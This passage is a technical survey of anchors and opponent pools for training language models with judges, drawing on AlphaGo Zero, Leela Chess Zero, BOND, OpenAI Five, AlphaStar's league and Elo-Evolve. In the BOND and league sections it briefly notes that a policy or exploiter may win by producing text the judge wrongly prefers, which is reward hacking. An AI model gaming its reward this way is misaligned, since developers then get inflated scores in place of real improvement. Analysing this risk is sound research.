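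Dropping the test lets weaker networks generate training games. In their main run, which had no test, Tian and colleagues saw large swings in strength that did not shrink when they lowered the learning rate. Between 300,000 and 400,000 steps, the network got worse when rated against the whole set of checkpoints, but ratings based only on matches between consecutive checkpoints did not show the decline. The run still ended about 150 Elo points above an earlier model that had beaten four leading professionals 20–0. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The team chose their final model, from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million, by playing checkpoints against one another. A developer can therefore train without a promotion test and still use matches to decide which model to release.

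Other open projects relaxed the test or removed it. *MiniZero* (2023), a framework for training such programs, generates games with the latest network. For KataGo, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept the lenient test shown in the table and ran it on two of the project's 28 graphics processors. KataGo's *Selfplay Training* guide describes the test as optional and recommends it mainly for catching bugs early on. It says that training without the test is faster and works perfectly well.

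Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer chess project, replaced its 55 per cent threshold in March 2018. Under the new rule, a new network took over unless it was more than 50 Elo points weaker, which corresponds to scoring less than about 43 per cent. Linscott (2018), in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, described this as close to always promoting. Some users blamed the rule for three dips in strength that took about 30 networks to recover from. Supporters replied that a network sometimes has to get slightly worse before it can get better, and that a strict test could trap it. The matches that users cited don't settle the dispute. One network came out 20 points ahead of the earlier peak and a later one about 40 points behind it, but the second figure came from only 64 games, so its standard error is about 40 points.

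In the same discussion, Michel Van den Bergh warned against measuring progress with promotion matches. If every new network is exactly as strong as the last, half of them will still win their matches, and a project that keeps only the winners will seem to improve steadily. AlphaGo Zero's stricter threshold reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Among 700 checkpoints of equal strength, about 14 would pass, each with a measured lead of at least 37 Elo points. Adding up those leads would show about 500 points of progress even though no network had improved.

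On this evidence, Go and chess programs don't need the test, at least when the developer watches for bugs. Search is probably much of the reason. Even a slightly weaker player finds better moves by searching than its network would choose alone, so the network can still learn from its games. A language model trained on win probabilities usually has no search, and its reward depends directly on the anchor.

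### Champions that replace one another in a circle

A promotion test is reliable only if a player who beats the champion is better overall, which may not be true when preferences are intransitive. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, the champion changes from A to C to B and back to A, even though each promotion goes to the better player in the pair.

Playing more games makes this worse, because the better player in each pair wins the match more reliably. The challenger fails a third of the time in a single game, but almost never in a 400-game match with a 55 per cent threshold. The threshold does protect against weak circles, such as one where each player beats the next only 52 per cent of the time. Most challengers then fail, and adding games at the same threshold makes them fail more often.

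*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) matched networks from different points in training on a small 7×7 board and easily found groups of three or more that regularly beat one another in such a circle. The researchers therefore rated each new network against a panel of 15 networks of varied strength. They believe the problem is mainly specific to 7×7 Go.

A developer could also require each challenger to beat all the former champions. In the example, C would replace A, but B could not replace C because it loses to A. This stops the cycle but doesn't find the equilibrium, which is to mix all three. C would stay champion only because of when it challenged. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five instead used leagues of past checkpoints as training opponents.

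### One verdict per stored answer

A language-model developer could apply the same idea to each prompt by storing the best answer so far and replacing it whenever the judge prefers a new one. But testing each new answer as thoroughly as AlphaGo Zero tested checkpoints would take 400 verdicts per prompt, or 3 million calls to the judge for one round over 7,500 prompts. The developer could instead replace the stored answer after a single verdict, which would take only one call per prompt each round.

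This rule is fragile because most challengers to a good stored answer are worse than it. Suppose the stored answer is better than 95 per cent of the policy's answers and the judge gets 10 per cent of comparisons wrong. The probability that a new answer is better and wins is $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$, while the probability that it is worse and wins is $0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.095$. About two-thirds of replacements would therefore make the anchor worse.

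The long-run result has a simple form if the policy doesn't change and the judge errs with the same probability $e$ on every comparison. Let $x$ be any percentile of the policy's answers, written as a fraction, and let $F$ be the share of the time that the stored answer ranks below it. The anchor rises past $x$ when it starts below, the new answer is above and the judge is right, which happens with probability $F(1-x)(1-e)$. It falls past $x$ with probability $(1-F)\,x\,e$. In the long run, the rises and falls must balance, so

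$$\frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{e}{1-e} \cdot \frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Setting $F = 1/2$ gives $x = 1 - e$. If the judge errs 10 per cent of the time, the stored answer is below the policy's 90th percentile half the time and below the policy's median a tenth of the time, however many answers the developer has tried. If the judge errs 30 per cent of the time, the typical "best answer so far" is only at the 70th percentile.

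If the judge's errors are independent, requiring three separate verdicts in the new answer's favour would raise that 70th percentile to about the 93rd. Real judges probably make fewer mistakes than the formula suggests when the difference between answers is clear. Their consistent biases are harder to deal with. An answer keeps its place by winning comparisons, so the answers that last longest will tend to be those the judge overrates, and asking the same judge again won't reveal that they are overrated.

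Testing whole policies is safer because a random error changes one result among many instead of replacing an anchor. A developer can compare a new checkpoint with the best one so far on 400 prompts, with one verdict per prompt, and promote the new one if it wins more than 55 per cent. If the judge flips 10 per cent of verdicts at random, a true win rate of 60 per cent looks like 58 per cent, so these errors make the test more conservative but do not favour the weaker checkpoint.

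### A standard the policy rarely meets

Even with a perfect judge, the reward weakens as the stored best answer improves. A new answer from an unchanged policy beats the best of $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, because it is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. The same is true of a stored best-of-$n$ anchor, but here $n$ keeps growing, and after a hundred answers the probability is only 1/101. The reward saturates because nearly every response loses, and its average falls even though the policy has not changed.

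Generating answers in groups delays this but doesn't prevent it. By the same argument, at least one of eight new answers beats the best of $n$ earlier ones with probability $8/(n+8)$. If training generates eight answers to each prompt on every pass through the data, half the groups contain a win on the second pass, and a tenth do on the tenth pass. The rest give GRPO no signal if the judge returns only verdicts. A group with a win usually has only one, which dominates the update as a lone loss does against a weak anchor. Training then depends heavily on a few lucky answers, or on the judge's mistakes.

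The signal lasts if the policy improves fast enough. Suppose that one answer from the improved policy is as good, on average and in its spread, as the best of $N$ answers from the original. It beats the best of $n$ original answers with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+n},$$

because the best of all $N + n$ is equally likely to be any of them. To keep winning half the time against the best of 64 answers, the policy must produce best-of-64 quality in a single attempt. This also explains why Jia and colleagues, in designing BRPO, could reject the best answer from an earlier round because the policy soon surpassed it. A best answer that stays fixed becomes too easy for a fast-improving policy, while one that the developer keeps replacing becomes too hard for a slow one.

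If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, taking their logarithm helps here, as it does with any anchor that is too strong.

### BOND's moving anchor

Choosing the best of $N$ samples improves a model's answers but takes $N$ times as much compute per request. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024), short for best-of-N distillation, trains the policy to produce answers of that quality in one attempt. A reward model ranks the answers, so the preferences can't be circular.

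Let $p(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that are no better than $y$. If answers rarely repeat or tie, the best of $N$ samples has the distribution

$$\pi_N(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{N-1}.$$

The extra factor is the chance that the other $N - 1$ samples are all no better. The resulting distribution is also the closed-form optimum for a reward of $\log p(y)$ with a KL weight of $\tau = 1/(N-1)$. Best-of-N sampling therefore amounts to training on the logarithm of the win probability against the starting model, with a KL penalty that weakens as $N$ grows.

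With a fixed anchor, the developer has to choose $N$ in advance, and a large $N$ makes training sensitive to small errors in estimating $p(y)$. Iterative BOND instead trains the policy towards the best of a small number, $n$, of answers from the anchor model, then makes the trained policy the new anchor and repeats. The best of two best-of-two answers is the best of four, so $M$ perfect rounds give best-of-$n^M$ quality. Ten such rounds with $n = 2$ would match the best of 1,024 original samples. At the end of each round, the policy would beat the current anchor only two-thirds of the time, so the comparison would still be informative.

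BOND replaces its anchor on a schedule, without a promotion test. In this respect it resembles AlphaZero more than AlphaGo Zero, because the anchor is a recent policy rather than the best answer found for each prompt.

Sessa and colleagues tested the moving anchor on summarising news articles, updating it every 1,000 steps. With a fixed anchor and $N$ set to 4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off early, and soonest for the smallest $N$. With a moving anchor and $n$ set to 2 or 4, it kept rising. Part of this difference is by design, because training with a fixed anchor aims only for best-of-$N$ quality. The moving anchor let training continue without a choice of $N$, but it gave essentially the same reward as the fixed one at any given KL divergence from the starting model.

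The practical version, J-BOND, draws one answer from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy's answer receives a reward of $-\log 16$, about −2.77, if it is worse than both, and 0 otherwise. An answer better than a share $p$ of the anchor's answers therefore receives an average reward of $-2.77(1-p)^2$. The constant 16 was chosen so that this average equals $\log 0.5$ at $p = 0.5$. The reward mainly discourages bad answers, and differs little between a good answer and an excellent one.

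J-BOND also trains the policy to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers. This could help with any anchor that is hard to beat, because a policy that always loses can still learn from the winning answer.

J-BOND's anchor is a moving average of the policy's weights, which shifts 2 per cent of the way towards the current weights at each step. On Google's Gemma 7B, this raised the reward as fast as copying the policy into the anchor every 50 steps, and kept the policy closer to the starting model. Munos and colleagues had found averaged weights to be a poor opponent, but they averaged over 1,000 steps or more, while J-BOND averages over about 50. On the smaller Gemma 2B, the reward rose faster when the anchor followed the policy more closely.

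Sessa and colleagues also found that J-BOND earned more reward at a given distance from the starting model than conventional reinforcement learning did at any of four KL weights. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models. The reward in these comparisons came from the same model that supplied the training signal, so a continually rising curve could include some reward hacking. A moving anchor removes the saturation that would otherwise have slowed the hacking.

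## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: leagues of past checkpoints

BOND discards its old anchor whenever it adopts a new one, and AlphaGo Zero did the same with its former champions. This is risky in a game with many possible strategies, because a policy that trains only against its latest opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones. Suppose an agent learns to defend against early raids. Raiding stops working, so the agent's opponent, a copy of itself, stops raiding. Defending then no longer helps the agent win, so it stops defending, and eventually an old version that raids would beat it.

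Self-play can go in circles, a problem that *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls "strategy collapse". *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) also warns of it. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the war game StarCraft II, both stored old versions of the policy and kept playing against them.

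### Responding to the average of the past

Training against past checkpoints goes back to fictitious play, which Brown proposed around 1950 and which also inspired Nash-EMA. In a symmetric game, the two players can share one history, so a developer can train each new policy to do as well as possible against an even mixture of all earlier ones.

In an example from Swamy and colleagues, A beats B with probability 0.7, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If each new policy responds only to the latest one, neither the policies nor their average ever reaches the equilibrium. Under fictitious play, a player who starts with A chooses C twice, then B ten times, then A twelve times, and the runs of each choice keep getting longer. The best response to the average policy wins 56 per cent of the time after 25 rounds, 53 per cent after 80 and 52 per cent after 164.

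The average policy converges but the latest policy does not, because the latest policy is always a single answer that some other answer beats at least 70 per cent of the time.

Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges in every two-player zero-sum game, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that its distance from equilibrium shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds. This holds for a family of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors, but Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten options per player in which the distance shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily small in other games.

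A league stores the past policies separately and picks one for each game, which gives a true mixture, unlike Nash-EMA's averaged weights.

### Choosing the mixture

An even mixture gives a hopeless early policy as much weight as a strong recent one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the developer choose the weights. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

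1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the results in a table.
2. Use the table to decide how often each stored policy should appear as an opponent.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the store.

Several older methods differ only in the second step.

| Method | Opponent for the new policy |
|---|---|
| Self-play | The policy now in training |
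| Iterated best response | The most recent stored policy |
| Fictitious play | Every stored policy, equally often |
| Double oracle | A Nash equilibrium among the stored policies |

The double oracle wastes no games on policies outside the equilibrium, but the new policy then never trains in situations that equilibrium play doesn't reach, so it may play badly against an unusual opponent. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every stored policy a small minimum share of the games.

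*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) compared these rules on two games where strategies largely beat one another in cycles. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas and tries to place more coins than the other in most of them. Responding to the even mixture and responding to the equilibrium did about equally well, and self-play did worst. A fourth rule did best. It trains each policy in the equilibrium against the opponents it already beats or ties, which produces a more varied set of specialists.

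The comparison put self-play at a disadvantage, though, because it compared one final policy with whole populations. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the policies that self-play produced during training, self-play slightly outperformed both the even mixture and the equilibrium at Blotto. At least in that game, having many policies to choose from at the end mattered more than training against them.

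### Strength and circles

Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each policy has a rating, and the result depends only on the difference in ratings. In the cyclic part, every policy's wins and losses cancel out on average.

The three-answer circle shows how this works. Subtract 1/2 from each win probability, so that A scores +0.2 against B, B scores +0.5 against C, and C scores +0.5 against A. Each answer's rating is its average score against all three answers, itself included: −0.1 for A, +0.1 for B and 0 for C. Subtracting the rating differences leaves

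- A against B: $0.2 - (-0.2) = 0.4$
- B against C: $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$
- C against A: $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$

What remains is a perfectly even game of rock-paper-scissors. The ratings put B first, as a reward model would, and miss the circle entirely.

If a game has only the transitive part, self-play is enough. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that games people enjoy have both a transitive and a cyclic part. In the paper's picture, strategies are stacked by strength, and the width at each height shows how many strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles. The stack is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody, wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrow again near the top.

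"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first, can be extremely long. In a game with many moves, two strategies can use their opening moves to identify themselves to each other, then play out whatever result a prearranged table assigns to that pair. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. In Go, each player can signal at least 1,000 bits before the result is decided, which allows a cycle of $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible player would use such strategies, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into these long cycles.

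Czarnecki and colleagues provide better evidence. They sampled about 1,000 players per game by varying the strength and random seed of search programs, and the real games they tried had the spinning-top shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform.

Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated training with a stored population. They started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest player that beat the population on average. With small populations, training cycled. Above a critical size, which varied between games, it reached the best players in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population size worked in a purely cyclic game.

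This helps explain why a league can produce one strong agent even though fictitious play guarantees only a good average policy. Near the narrow top, a single policy can beat nearly everything below it. It also suggests that a policy that starts higher up needs a smaller league. Search and imitation of human players both raise the starting point, and AlphaZero, which used search, trained without stored opponents.

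### OpenAI Five: one game in five against the past

OpenAI Five used a copy of the same network, with about 159 million parameters, to control each of the five heroes on its Dota 2 team. The network trained with PPO over ten months, starting without any data from human games. It played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past versions.

Every ten iterations, the system added a copy of the current policy to the pool. Each of the $N$ past opponents had a quality score $q_i$, and the system chose opponent $i$ with probability

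$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

A new opponent started with the highest score in the pool. If a past opponent won, its score stayed the same. If the current policy won, the system lowered the opponent's score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}, \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for how rarely the system picks some opponents. If the current policy beats opponent $i$ with probability $w_i$, the average change in $q_i$ per game against the past is

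$$-\,p_i \times w_i \times \frac{\eta}{N p_i} = -\frac{\eta\,w_i}{N}.$$

An opponent's average decline therefore depends on the share of its games that it loses, not on how often it plays. With 100 opponents in the pool, the odds of selecting one that loses half its games, relative to one that loses 99 per cent, grow by a factor of $e$ in about 20,000 games against past checkpoints.

Individual updates can be abrupt, however. In the same pool, an opponent with an average chance of selection loses 1 per cent of its weight when beaten, while one with a hundredth of that chance loses 63 per cent. No result raises a score, so if the policy later forgets how to beat that opponent, the opponent's chance of selection recovers only as the others' scores fall.

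The pool also gave a rough measure of progress. Berner and colleagues found that when the policy was improving quickly, the scores of older versions fell steeply. When progress slowed, the policy played against a much wider range of its past versions.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4 per cent of them. That figure includes wins in games that the human team abandoned, and without those games it would be 99.0 per cent. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so at least one team won more than once, and a few weaknesses evidently survived training.

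None of this shows how much the past opponents contributed. Training was so expensive that Berner and colleagues chose many details without fully testing them, and the system's overall success is weak evidence for the 80/20 split.

### AlphaStar's three kinds of agent

Past versions of a policy play in many of the same ways as the current one. If none of them used a certain attack, training against all of them won't prepare the policy for it. AlphaStar's league therefore included agents trained to find such attacks.

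All the agents started from networks trained to imitate human players. StarCraft II has three races, each with its own units, and for each race the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all stored players; 15% main exploiters and old main agents that it has forgotten how to beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
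| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions if the current ones are too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | All stored players | After beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, not play well in general. If it finds a trick that beats them, a frozen copy of it joins the league, and the main agents have to learn to counter it. Resetting the exploiter then makes it more likely to find a different trick. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat.

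Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players. The final main agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players on the official server. The networks trained only by imitation ranked above 84 per cent. AlphaStar played anonymously, so these results don't show how well it would perform against people who could study it and play it repeatedly.

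### Prioritised fictitious self-play

With hundreds of stored players, choosing opponents evenly wastes many games on players the agent nearly always beats. AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with probability

$$\frac{f\big(P(A \text{ beats } B)\big)}{\sum_{C} f\big(P(A \text{ beats } C)\big)},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents and $f$ is a weighting function. By default, $f(x) = (1-x)^k$, which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often. A larger $k$ concentrates more of the games on them. The alternative, $f(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

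The table gives the probabilities for a league of four opponents, with $k = 2$.

| How often the agent beats the opponent | Even choice (%) | $f = (1-x)^2$ (%) | $f = x(1-x)$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 75.7 | 20.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 23.4 | 56.8 |
| 90% | 25 | 0.9 | 20.5 |
| 99% | 25 | 0.01 | 2.3 |

The second function, $x(1-x)$, equals the slope of the reward under the Bradley–Terry model, $p(1-p)$, so each opponent's chance of being chosen is proportional to how much a small improvement would raise the agent's chance of beating it. In this league, the average slope is 0.110 with uniform choice, 0.127 with $(1-x)^2$ and 0.179 with $x(1-x)$. Always choosing the evenly matched opponent would give the maximum, 0.25, but the agent would never play the other three.

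The default function accepts less slope in order to choose the agent's hardest opponents more often. Suppose the agent beats 99 stored players 90 per cent of the time but beats one exploiter only 10 per cent of the time. If every opponent is equally likely to be chosen, the exploiter appears in 1 per cent of games, so the agent can almost ignore it and still have an excellent average. The function $x(1-x)$ also gives the exploiter 1 per cent of games, because it weights an opponent that wins 90 per cent of the time the same as one that loses 90 per cent of the time. With the default, $(1-x)^2$, the exploiter appears in 45 per cent of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a move from maximising the average result towards maximising the worst one.

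### What the ablation found

To compare rules for choosing opponents, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments with one race, one map and no exploiters. They rated the resulting agents against a separate set of test players. They also measured forgetting as each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Worst win rate against a past version (%) |
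|---|---|---|
| All past versions, chosen evenly | 1,143 | 69 |
| Past versions, chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70 |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46 |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71 |

Self-play produced a strong agent that was prone to forgetting. On average, one of its past versions could beat it more than half the time. Mixing in past opponents fixed this with no apparent loss of strength, but hardly any gain. On the paper's Elo scale, a lead of 21 points means winning about 51 per cent of games, which is less than the same lead means on the usual scale.

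Playing only past versions prevented forgetting just as well but made the agent much weaker. Saturation probably explains part of this, because many old versions are too easy to beat. PFSP avoids the easiest ones and gained 130 points over choosing past versions with equal probability, but it was still far behind self-play. PFSP without self-play left out the current agent, which was usually the strongest opponent available.

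These runs lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth as long as the full training. If the agents saved copies at the usual interval, each had only about five past versions by the end. Forgetting may be a bigger problem in a longer run, which would make past opponents more valuable than they appear in the table.

Exploiters made much more difference to strength. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. But 20 of the 57 or so test players were early league exploiters from the full training run. An agent that had practised against exploiters would be better prepared for these opponents, so part of the gain may be specific to this test.

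Staying close to human play mattered at least as much. Adding a KL penalty towards the imitation network raised AlphaStar's rating from 1,020 to 1,400, and a further reward for following build orders from human games raised it to 1,540. Language-model training normally starts from a strong model and uses a KL penalty, so it may already have much of what a league would provide.

The full league contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles, but few among its best agents. In games between agents of the Protoss race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter and about 200 that included only main agents. This fits the spinning-top picture, since exploiters are specialists that aren't especially strong overall. But the counts don't independently confirm that picture, because main agents also trained specifically to keep beating their past versions.

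### How far the parallel with language models holds

A language-model developer could copy these methods by saving checkpoints and using PFSP to choose which ones to use as anchors. But a game differs from a judge's comparison in important ways.

The rules of a game decide who wins, so an exploiter that beats AlphaStar has found a real weakness in its play. But an exploiter trained against a language-model judge could win by finding text that the judge wrongly prefers. PFSP would then make the problem worse, because in the example with 100 stored players, the main policy would face this exploiter in 45 per cent of its comparisons, and the easiest way to stop losing might be to produce such text too. A developer would need to check an exploiter's winning answers with people or a different judge before adding it to the league.

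Games also have this problem to some extent. OpenAI Five's reward included points for things like collecting resources, because winning alone gave too sparse a signal. Berner and colleagues found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55 per cent against the unmodified version. Training had apparently missed this improvement because the change barely affected the reward. They could see the discrepancy because the game recorded who had won, whereas with a learned judge there is often no such record.

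**In a game, the opponent changes what the agent sees.** An agent whose opponents never raid gets no practice defending against raids, so it can forget how. A language model that answers a single prompt doesn't see its opponent, the anchor, before it writes. The anchor affects only the reward, and the prompts determine which situations the policy practises. A model can still forget how to write poetry if the training prompts no longer include requests for it, but the solution is to add poetry prompts rather than old checkpoints as opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues make a similar point about single-player tasks, where varied environments serve the same purpose as varied opponents.

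The signalling argument for very long circles also fails here, because two answers can't react to each other. Answers can still form a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do in one move, but the circle has to come from the judge's preferences. In the measurements described earlier, good judges gave circular verdicts on a few per cent of trios, and some of those verdicts were noise. Answering a prompt therefore seems much more like a transitive game than like StarCraft.

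If the judge fits Bradley–Terry, old checkpoints only weaken the signal. Balduzzi and colleagues show that in such a game every opponent pushes the policy in the same direction, and only the size of the push varies. If the policy beats its old checkpoints 95 per cent of the time, the slope of the win probability against them is about a fifth of the slope against the current policy, so OpenAI Five's 80/20 split would reduce the average slope by 16 per cent. That is a modest reduction if the old checkpoints keep the policy from going in circles, but they have little benefit if the judge's preferences contain no cycles.

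The parallel is closer when models respond to each other, as in a debate or a negotiation. The opponent's words are then part of the policy's input, and a policy trained only against recent versions of itself could lose its ability to counter an old tactic.

A league takes a lot of computing even for games, and large models add to the storage and loading time. *TStarBot-X* (2020) followed AlphaStar's design with a smaller league, generating training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learning from it at 1/30. AlphaStar's network has 139 million parameters and needs only 55 million of them to play. Storing 900 checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter language model would take about 126 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and loading a different one for each batch would be slow.

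When models answer prompts in one shot, the developer can save a past checkpoint's answers and discard the checkpoint itself. A StarCraft opponent has to respond to the agent's moves, so the league must keep the whole network, but an answer to a prompt doesn't depend on what the other model writes. Training already produces the answers, because the policy that writes them will later be a past checkpoint. At 500 tokens per answer, saving one answer from each of 900 checkpoints to each of 7,500 prompts would take roughly 14 gigabytes.

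The developer could then draw anchors from these saved answers, using PFSP with each checkpoint's average win rate across prompts. With $f = x(1-x)$, this would resemble the rating-based matching that Elo-Evolve applies to outside models. However, each prompt would gain new opponents only when training returned to it, so ten passes through the data would provide answers from only ten points in the policy's history.

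## Elo-Evolve: a pool of outside language models matched by rating

A policy's old checkpoints are usually weaker than the policy, but other models can be stronger. A developer can also collect their answers before training starts. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) chooses among such models with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players.

Elo-Evolve trains Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against three other Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B. Each opponent answered every training prompt in advance. During training, the system draws one opponent for each prompt, and a judge (Qwen3-14B) compares each of the policy's responses with that opponent's stored answer. A response earns a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. Only the policy changes during training, although the paper calls this co-evolution.

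### How the matching works

If the policy has rating $R$ and opponent $k$ has rating $R_k$, the Elo system expects the policy to win with probability

$$E_k = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_k - R)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. After a batch of $N$ comparisons, the system updates the policy's rating:

$$R \leftarrow R + K\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i - E_i), \qquad K = 32,$$

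where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $E_i$ is the expected win probability against the opponent in comparison $i$. Taken literally, this would make the rating jump about wildly. A policy that won half of 128 comparisons when the system expected 43 per cent would gain nearly 300 points in one step. The ratings in the paper climb over hundreds of steps, so the code probably averages over the batch.

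The probability of drawing opponent $k$ falls with the rating gap:

$$p_k \propto \exp\big(-|R - R_k|/T\big).$$

The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the system prefers close matches. The policy starts at 1,350, and the table gives its first opponents.

| Opponent | Rating | Expected win rate for the policy (%) | Drawn at $T = 20$ (%) | Drawn at $T = 200$ (%) | Drawn at $T = 2000$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
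| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,400 | 42.9 | 99.99997 | 78.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,700 | 11.8 | 0.00003 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,000 | 2.3 | practically 0 | 3.9 | 28.5 |

At $T = 20$ the policy faces only the opponent closest to it in rating, and at $T = 2000$ the choice is almost random. Zhao and colleagues found that $T = 200$ worked best. A value near that makes sense because, for large rating gaps, the slope of the win probability, $p(1-p)$, shrinks in proportion to $\exp(-\text{gap}/174)$, so $T = 200$ comes close to choosing opponents by how much a small improvement would raise the reward. AlphaStar's $x(1-x)$ weighting, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also describes, uses that slope directly, but with measured win rates instead of ratings.

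### The pool against its members

Zhao and colleagues also trained the policy against single opponents. The table gives results after 500 steps. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten.

| Opponent during training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Win rate corrected for length (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.4 | 33.6 | 7.84 |
| None (scores from a reward model) | 49.0 | 37.4 | 7.79 |
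| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.6 | 35.7 | 7.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 | 35.8 | 7.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2 | 35.6 | 7.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 34.3 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8 | 31.9 | 7.90 |
| Pool of three | 51.2 | 38.0 | 7.82 |

Training against the pool gives the same raw win rate as training against the best fixed opponent, the 32B model. After correction for length, the pool leads the best fixed opponent by 2.2 points, but only at step 500. At steps 100 and 300, the best fixed opponent among the pool's members was within 0.2 points of it. The paper reports no repeated runs, and each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points.

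Zhao and colleagues report that training against a fixed opponent works better than training on reward-model scores, and that training against the pool works better still. The advantage of fixed opponents over reward-model scores doesn't hold at step 500. Training on reward-model scores gave a higher raw win rate than training against two of the pool's three members, and a higher length-corrected win rate than training against any fixed opponent in the table. The reward model and the pairwise judge are also different models, so the results don't cleanly isolate the effect of comparing responses instead of scoring them.

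The pool may still be useful because a developer doesn't know beforehand which fixed opponent will work best. Here, the wrong choice among the three would have lowered the raw win rate by up to five points. But the opponent's strength mattered surprisingly little once it was at least as good as the starting policy. Training against the starting model's own answers gave raw win rates between 44.5 and 49.2 per cent at the three checkpoints, in the same range as training against a 70-billion-parameter opponent. Only training against the 1.5B model gave much worse results, as expected, since the policy could probably beat it easily from the start.

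The learning algorithm made a larger difference. With the same fixed 14B opponent, GRPO reached 48.2 per cent, while the researchers' version of Direct Nash Optimization, which trains on pairs of winning and losing answers, reached only 32.5 per cent, slightly below the untrained model.

### Did an opponent get worse?

The pool's MT-Bench score fell from 8.04 at step 300 to 7.82 at step 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-8B, which had become the main opponent and had itself "degraded significantly", from 8.15 to 7.86. They give the same explanation for a larger fall at $T = 20$, where the policy's AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 50.8 to 43.6 per cent at step 900.

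This can't be right, because Qwen3-8B generated its answers before training began and the system only looked them up, so they were the same at step 900 as at step 1. The figures 8.15 and 7.86 are the scores of the policy trained against Qwen3-8B, not of Qwen3-8B itself.

The fall on MT-Bench may need no special explanation. The policy trained against the 1.5B model was never trained against Qwen3-8B, yet its score fell further over the same steps, from 8.13 to 7.76. Scores fell at least slightly in five of the six fixed-opponent runs. Each setting was run only once, so much of this could be noise.

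The fall at $T = 20$ is too large to dismiss as benchmark noise. The most likely cause seems to be over-optimisation against the training judge, whose verdicts determine the rating. That run ended with the highest rating of the three temperatures, about 2,400, even though its benchmark score fell sharply.

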